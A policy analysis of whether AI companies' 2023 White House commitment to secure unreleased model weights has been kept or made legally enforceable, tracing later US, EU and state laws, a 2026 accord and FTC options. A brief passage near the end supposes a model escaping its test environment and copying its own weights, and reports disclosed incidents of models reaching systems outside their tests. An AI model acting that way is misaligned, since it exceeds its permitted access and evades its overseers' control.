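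The public learns of a theft only if somebody notices it and somebody discloses it. A theft can go unnoticed because copying the weights leaves the originals in place. A company that does notice may stay silent to protect its reputation or to avoid alerting the thief to an investigation. The commitment does not require the company to tell the public, and whether a law does depends on the date, the place and the kind of incident.

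The absence of known thefts is weaker evidence that none occurred when fewer thefts become known. Suppose, for example, that an observer initially estimates a 20% chance that someone has stolen a signatory's weights. If companies notice half of such thefts, and 60% of those they notice become public, any theft has a 30% chance of becoming known. An observer who hears of no theft should then lower the estimate only to about 15%. If 90% of thefts became known, the estimate should fall to about 2%. Nobody knows the real percentages, but the known incidents suggest that discovery and disclosure are often slow.

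| Incident | Start | Company became aware | Public learned | What brought it to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's forum | Early 2023 | By April 2023 | July 2024 | Two people spoke to a newspaper |
| Ding's first series of uploads at Google | May 2022 | December 2023 | March 2024 | Google learned of his appearance at a conference |
| Email intrusion at Microsoft | May 2023 or earlier | June 2023 | July 2023 | A customer's alarm |

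All three cases came to light mainly through something other than the company's routine monitoring or a prompt announcement. One might have stayed hidden if the thief had avoided the conference, and another if the customer had not built the alarm. The start of the Microsoft intrusion is also uncertain because the company normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days. A company that discovers a theft of weights after such logs have expired may be unable to tell what was taken.

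These cases are also a biased sample because they include only incidents that somebody discovered. Thefts that are still hidden would probably have longer delays, if they were ever found. The Board found that cloud companies do not always publicise flaws they can fix without their customers' help, and recommended that they disclose incidents even when no regulation requires it.

The lack of a known leak is better evidence against some kinds of theft than others. An angry employee who wanted to embarrass a company would probably put its weights on the internet, where researchers and journalists would soon notice them. A criminal who sold copies to many buyers would also risk exposure. The lack of any such release since a company signed is fairly good evidence that nobody has stolen its leading model to publish it. It is weaker evidence against theft by a foreign intelligence service, which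 would have every reason to keep its copy secret. State theft was the danger officials stressed most in 2023.

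## Did later laws and agreements make the promise enforceable?

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required some companies to tell the government how they protect their weights. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. European and Californian laws have since gone further and carry penalties for some failures, but neither enforces the 2023 promise. Several of the sixteen signatories are probably not covered by either, because they are too small or their models are not advanced enough.

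### The duty to report to the government

The order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, for example by helping novices make biological weapons. Each company had to report "the ownership and possession of the model weights" and "the physical and cybersecurity measures taken to protect those model weights". Until the Commerce Department set its own conditions, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations), or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

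The order's reporting requirement on possession went further than the White House promise, which most naturally covered only a company's own weights. OpenAI, for instance, would have had to report that Microsoft held a copy of a covered model. But the order did not require any particular protection, so a company that left its weights unprotected could have complied by reporting this truthfully.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began with a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024. According to the rule it later proposed in the Federal Register (2024), the survey went to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models, and collected the information the order called for. The answers therefore presumably describe how companies protected their weights six months after the first of them signed, and may be the closest thing to the missing baseline for the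 promise. However, the law under which the Bureau collected the answers forbids publishing them unless the President decides that withholding them is contrary to the national defense.

The rule, proposed on September 11, 2024, would have made the survey permanent. A company planning a training run of more than 10^26 operations within six months would notify the Bureau, which would send it questions. The company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete an unfinished answer and seven days to clarify one. The questions would have to cover four subjects, including model weights, for which the rule used the order's wording. A company that no longer had such plans would have to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters.

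Under this system, officials could have compared companies' security in confidence, without showing thieves which company's was weakest. It would also have required little work. The Bureau thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and it estimated 5,000 hours of work a year for all new respondents together, or about 330 hours each if there were 15.

The Bureau proposed to rely on written answers, which a company could get wrong or embellish. But the Defense Production Act, the law behind the rule, also lets the government inspect premises and records and take sworn testimony. The proposal set no penalty of its own, but under the Act, someone who wilfully refuses to provide information risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The fine would be negligible for a large AI company, though the prison term might deter its executives.

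One weakness of the rule was its threshold, which the Bureau acknowledged was higher than the computing power used to train "all or virtually all models in use". Like the July 2023 scope clause, the rule mostly covered models that did not exist yet.

### The revocation, and who said they would keep their promises

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. Comments on the proposed rule had closed just over three months earlier, and the Bureau had not issued a final version. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists 78 revoked orders and memoranda. The list does not include the companies' voluntary commitments, which no administration has formally withdrawn. A president could release the companies from their promise to the White House, but he could not revoke it like an order, because the companies made it themselves.

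The revocation removed the instruction to collect information about weights but not the power to do so. Congress granted that power in the Defense Production Act, and an earlier executive order, which is not on the list of revoked orders, passed it to the Commerce Department. A future administration could ask companies the same questions without a new law.

FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, published shortly before Trump's inauguration, reports that the outlet asked all sixteen signatories whether they would keep their promises under his administration. Only Inflection and Scale AI clearly said they would. Nvidia said its position had not changed, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce gave general answers about working with the new administration, responsible AI or regulation. The article quotes no answer from Google,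 Meta, Apple, Adobe, Cohere, Palantir or Stability AI.

These answers are weak evidence of how companies protected their weights. The three companies that most clearly reaffirmed their promises had all scored zero on weight security, while Anthropic and Microsoft had scored two points each. A company may also decline to comment to avoid praising one president's programme under the next. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals told FedScoop that companies were unlikely to stop investing in the areas the commitments covered. This is especially plausible for weight security, because the commercial value of weights did not change with the administration. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, however, expected less federal pressure on companies to act in the public interest.

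At least one signatory, OpenAI, was still citing voluntary promises in June 2026. Its *a blueprint for a federal framework* listed White House voluntary commitments, presumably those of 2023, among the building blocks of a US safety framework and described them as "already adopted" by frontier developers.

### Seoul repeated the promise

In May 2024, while the order was still in force, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul organised by South Korea and the United Kingdom. The clause on weights repeats the heading of the White House promise word for word and lists it among several current best practices that the companies would implement.

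More importantly, the Seoul commitments extended the promise to seven companies that had not made it to the White House, including France's Mistral, China's Zhipu AI and, in the United States, Elon Musk's xAI. The other nine of the sixteen signatories had already made it: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The Seoul text also improved the scope by covering models that "match or exceed" the abilities of the most advanced ones. In 2023 it would have covered GPT-4, which the July clause excluded.

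Companies also agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and to be open about how they carried out their commitments. They could withhold details if publishing them would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree that outweighed the public benefit, but they were still supposed to share them with trusted parties, including their own governments. The text does not specify what evidence to share, require any government to examine it or set a penalty for a company that shares nothing.

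### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is much stricter. It requires a company that offers a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" to ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American order.

"Adequate" is about as vague as "appropriately secure" in the White House text. The details are in a code of practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission and companies can sign to show how they comply. Under its safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, signatories commit to naming the attackers their security is meant to stop. These must include insiders, outside attackers without state backing, and any others the company should expect.

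Under the code, a company must protect a model until its parameters, meaning its weights, "are made publicly available for download or securely deleted". Launching a paid service therefore doesn't end the duty, which settles the doubt about "unreleased" in the 2023 promise. The code's appendix calls for measures such as a register of every device and location that holds the weights, encryption, multi-factor authentication and background checks. OpenAI's 2026 governance framework describes many of the same measures.

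The code exempts any model less capable than one that anyone can download, on the reasoning that a thief gains little by stealing something worse than a free alternative. If a developer publishes a very strong open-weight model, the code therefore stops requiring protection for the weights of every weaker proprietary model, even though those models have not changed.

Companies that sign send their safety framework and a report on each covered model to the EU's AI Office, which can ask for more. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

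Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code, but Meta refused. Meta must still comply with the Act if it offers a covered model in Europe, but it has to show compliance in another way. By early October 2026, the Commission had been able to issue fines for only about two months, so there is little basis for judging how much security it will accept as adequate.

### California, New York and Illinois

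California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 1, 2026, comes closest to the White House promise in its wording. A large frontier developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it secures "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but this duty applies only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law does not define "unreleased", so the term remains as ambiguous as it was in the promise.

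The law also requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, though, much like the White House promise, it lets each company choose its own standard. If a company writes that two people approve every copy of its weights, and an investigator finds that any senior engineer can make one alone, the company has broken the law. If it had written only that it takes reasonable precautions, the investigator might struggle to find a violation.

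A company may remove details from the published framework to protect its cybersecurity or trade secrets. It must describe the nature of what it removed and keep the full version for five years, which the state could examine in an investigation. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a company follows its framework, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

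Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes, so it might worry more about a public lawsuit than about the fine.

The duty to report incidents is narrow. Companies must report the theft of a frontier model's weights to the state's Office of Emergency Services if it "results in death or bodily injury". A foreign intelligence service could copy a model and study it in secret without injuring anyone, so the kind of theft that American officials feared most in 2023 could go unreported under this clause.

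New York's RAISE Act comes into force on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. New York allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, while California generally gives them 15 days. Developers that have already written a framework for California will probably need to add little about protecting their weights.

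Illinois' SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, which could provide the evidence that all outside reviewers of the White House promise lacked. But if auditors check only whether a company follows its own framework, without staging a theft to test its defenses, they could report full compliance with rules that are too weak to protect the weights.

| Instrument | Duty on weights | Who must comply | Who sees the evidence | Maximum penalty |
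|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 to January 2025 | Report who holds them and how the company protects them | Developers above 10^26 operations | Commerce Department, in confidence | $10,000 or a year in prison under the Defense Production Act |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards | Companies that signed | The public in part; governments "as appropriate" | None |
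| EU AI Act and code of practice | Provide adequate protection against attackers that the company names | Providers of models with systemic risk; the code binds those that signed | AI Office | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| California's SB 53 | Describe protections for unreleased weights and follow the description | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | The public, with some details removed | $1 million per violation |

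A federal law could extend the state rules to the whole country. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed writing recent and pending state laws on frontier AI into federal law, an approach it calls "reverse federalism" (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). The same week, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act.

### Has any law ended the promise?

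The 2023 commitments last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" come into force. If one of the later laws meets that description, the commitments may already have expired.

The 2023 order probably did not replace the promise. It required companies to report on how they protected model weights but did not require them to protect the weights, and the rule that would have made its requirements lasting never took effect. If the order did replace the promise, its revocation might have left companies with neither a rule nor a promise, because nothing in the commitments revives a promise that has ended.

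California's law covers unreleased weights and requires public reports. But it does not cover several other subjects of the commitments, such as marking AI-generated content, which California regulates separately. It is also only a state law. The White House said in July 2023 that it would follow the commitments with an executive order and bipartisan legislation, which suggests officials expected federal rules to replace the commitments.

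The EU's AI Act is the strongest candidate for having ended the promise, because it covers testing, cybersecurity, incident reports and the marking of AI-generated content in a single law. A company could argue that the Act counts because the commitments do not specify whose regulations qualify. But it would be odd for European rules to end a promise to protect American national security, particularly for models that a company never offers in Europe.

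The promise probably still applies, at least to companies and models that these laws do not cover. Palantir, Adobe and Stability AI, for instance, probably do not meet California's thresholds. If they hold unreleased weights within the scope of the promise, the promise may be their only public commitment to the US government to protect those weights. In practice, each company can decide whether it is still bound.

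### The order and the accord of 2026

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government reviews of frontier models. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the order states that it does not authorize a mandatory licensing system. The firm also expected a replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule, an export control that had covered some model weights before the administration rescinded it in 2025. Export controls restrict where a company may send its weights, which gives the company a reason to keep track of copies, but licensing rules do not stop someone from stealing them.

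The framework for these reviews was not public. On September 9, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the President to publish it. The government may well have asked companies about weight security during the reviews, but outsiders could not tell whether the framework required it to.

Twenty days after that letter, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* sets out its four points almost in full. Each company will:

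- monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models (whether they behave as intended), and make sure that they do not hack or access systems in unintended ways
- give an internal team the power to check that these controls work
- hire an external auditor or evaluator to assess the same thing
- have an independent committee of its board oversee the work and receive the reports.

None of the accord's four points mentions weights, theft or insiders, which were the subject of the 2023 promise. The accord is mainly about protecting people from harm caused by AI models. It lists cybersecurity, alongside biological and chemical threats, as an area in which companies should monitor what their models can do.

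The accord and the 2023 commitment overlap in one case. A model that broke out of its test environment and copied its own weights to another computer would presumably be accessing technical systems in an unintended way, so the accord's controls should cover it. Infosecurity Magazine links the accord's language on hacking to incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed, in which models reached systems outside their tests. The accord does not address an employee who steals weights by carrying them out on a hard drive.

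An auditor might still find weaknesses in weight security, for instance while checking whether a company isolates its models properly. But the auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. The accord does not set technical standards for the audits or name the auditors, as The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes. It also does not specify a common testing method, according to Kumari's *US AI accord*. Companies need not publish the results, according to PYMNTS, and there are no penalties.

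The external audit is still a real improvement on 2023, when the companies did not promise one for weights. It would be fairly easy to extend, because the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, which could cover the security of weights. They also accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

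Only five of the sixteen companies that made the 2023 promise signed the accord, so it changes nothing for the other eleven, including Microsoft and Amazon.

As of early October 2026, there was no public standard for the audits and no published result. A separate order of September 29 called for a proposed federal definition of super intelligence by November 28. A definition might help determine which systems future rules cover, but it would not by itself require anyone to protect model weights.

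### Could the Federal Trade Commission enforce a broken promise?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, can act against companies that deceive them. According to a commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, this makes the 2026 accord somewhat enforceable even though it sets no penalties, because the companies made their commitments in public and the FTC might punish one that broke them. The same argument applies to the 2023 promise.

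The FTC's 2020 case against Zoom offers some precedent. The FTC accused the video-meeting company of promising users end-to-end encryption, which prevents even the provider from reading a conversation, when its encryption was weaker. Zoom settled without paying a fine, but it had to set up a security programme and let an independent assessor review it every two years. A similar order for model weights would provide much of what the White House promise lacks, including regular independent review.

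The FTC can also demand internal documents before it brings a case. In an investigation of weight security, these could include access records and alerts that security staff ignored. This power may be the strongest part of the argument, because an investigator could learn whether a company had done what it said even if the company published nothing.

To win a deception case, however, the FTC has to show that a company's statement or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and mattered to their decisions. Zoom's claim was a specific technical statement about the product its users chose, whereas the 2023 promise was to "invest" in safeguards and to run a "robust" programme. A company that had spent some money and bought monitoring software could defend itself quite easily. It could also argue that the promise had ended or did not cover the model in question.

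It is harder still to show that the promise mattered to consumers. Someone who pays for a chatbot gets the same service whether or not a foreign state has copied the model. A business that stores its own model with a cloud provider has a stronger case, since it may have chosen the provider because of what the provider said about protecting weights.

The FTC would usually have a stronger case over a later, more precise statement than over the promise itself. OpenAI has written that several people must approve access to its weights. If that were false, the FTC would have a specific claim to compare with the company's records. The drawback is that companies take on more legal risk with each such statement, while those that published nothing about their weights have given the FTC almost nothing to check.

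The penalties for misleading the public about weights are also uncertain. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement of this kind, so it would probably impose an order first and seek fines only if the company broke it. Those fines can be large. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of breaking a 2012 privacy order.

The Cato Institute raises further unanswered questions about the accord, which does not specify who decides whether controls are "robust", whether a good audit would protect a company from legal action, or which sanctions the government might use. Cato worries that officials could punish companies they dislike with little justification. An FTC case over the 2023 promise would also raise the questions of who decides what is "robust" and which sanctions the government might use.
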